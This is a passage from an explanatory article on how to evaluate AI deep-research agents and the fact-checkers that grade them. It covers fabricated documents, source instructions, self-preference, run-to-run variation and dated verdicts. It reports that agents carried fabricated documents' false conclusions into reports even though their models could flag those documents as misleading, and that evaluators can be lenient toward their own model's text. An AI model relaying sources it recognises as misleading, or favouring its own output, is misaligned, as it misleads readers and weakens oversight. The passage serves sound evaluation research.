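Five models with search, including the three that had powered the agents, also judged each fabricated document by itself. The team kept only the 5,933 documents that all five flagged as misleading, so their agreement doesn't measure how often the models detect such documents. The three models could recognise these documents as misleading, but the agents they powered still included the documents' conclusions in reports. An evaluator might therefore benefit from examining its decisive source separately before relying on it.

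Instructing the writer to choose better sources can also help. When Zhu and colleagues told it to rely on primary sources, or on independent ones that didn't just repeat the same claim, the share of DeerFlow reports that reached the false conclusion fell to between 37% and 57%. Combining these instructions with the checker worked best for two of the models, but with Intern-S1-Pro, 62% of reports still reached the false conclusion, more than with either measure alone.

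An evaluator may also be too lenient towards text written by its own model. Searching seems to help. In Badshah and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 accepted fewer of its own short answers when it looked them up than when it judged from memory. Using an evaluator from a different developer is still a sensible precaution, but it offers little protection if both models read the same bad page.

### Repeating a verdict later

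Two runs can give different verdicts on the same claim because the model made different choices, the search engine returned different pages, or the pages themselves changed. Wang and colleagues published no test of how much their fact-checking agent's verdicts vary between runs. They did score report quality three times and got the same ranking each time, with standard deviations of at most 0.08 points on a ten-point scale, but the judge that gives those scores reads only the report and never searches.

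Storing the evidence lets reviewers tell these causes apart. If the evaluator keeps the text of every page it used, a reviewer can repeat only the final judgment on the same text. If the verdict changes, the judgment is unstable. If it changes only when the reviewer repeats the whole search, the cause is more likely to be the search or changes on the web.

DeepResearchEval's records aren't complete enough for a reader to examine wrong verdicts one by one. The excerpt from each source may be a summary, and the format has no field for the source's full text or the date the agent visited it. If a page has changed since then, the reader can't tell whether the agent misread it.

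DeepFact-Bench's saved versions let researchers rescore old verdicts, but they preserve the answer key without the web pages behind it. Copyright can also limit what researchers share. For some third-party material, Huang and colleagues plan to release identifiers or derived data instead of the full text. A developer could keep such pages privately and publish a checksum, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered it.

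A verdict also needs to include the date the claim refers to and the date the evaluator checked it. A 2024 report that gave Norvale's council 31 seats was correct, because the reform came a year later. An evaluator that checked the report in 2026 against the current number would wrongly return "contradicted". DeepResearchEval's agent receives the current date, and most of its research tasks were meant to include a time limit, but its labelling rules don't specify which date applies. With a verdict of "supported as of 2024, checked in 2026", a reader would know that the number was correct in 2024 and might have changed since.
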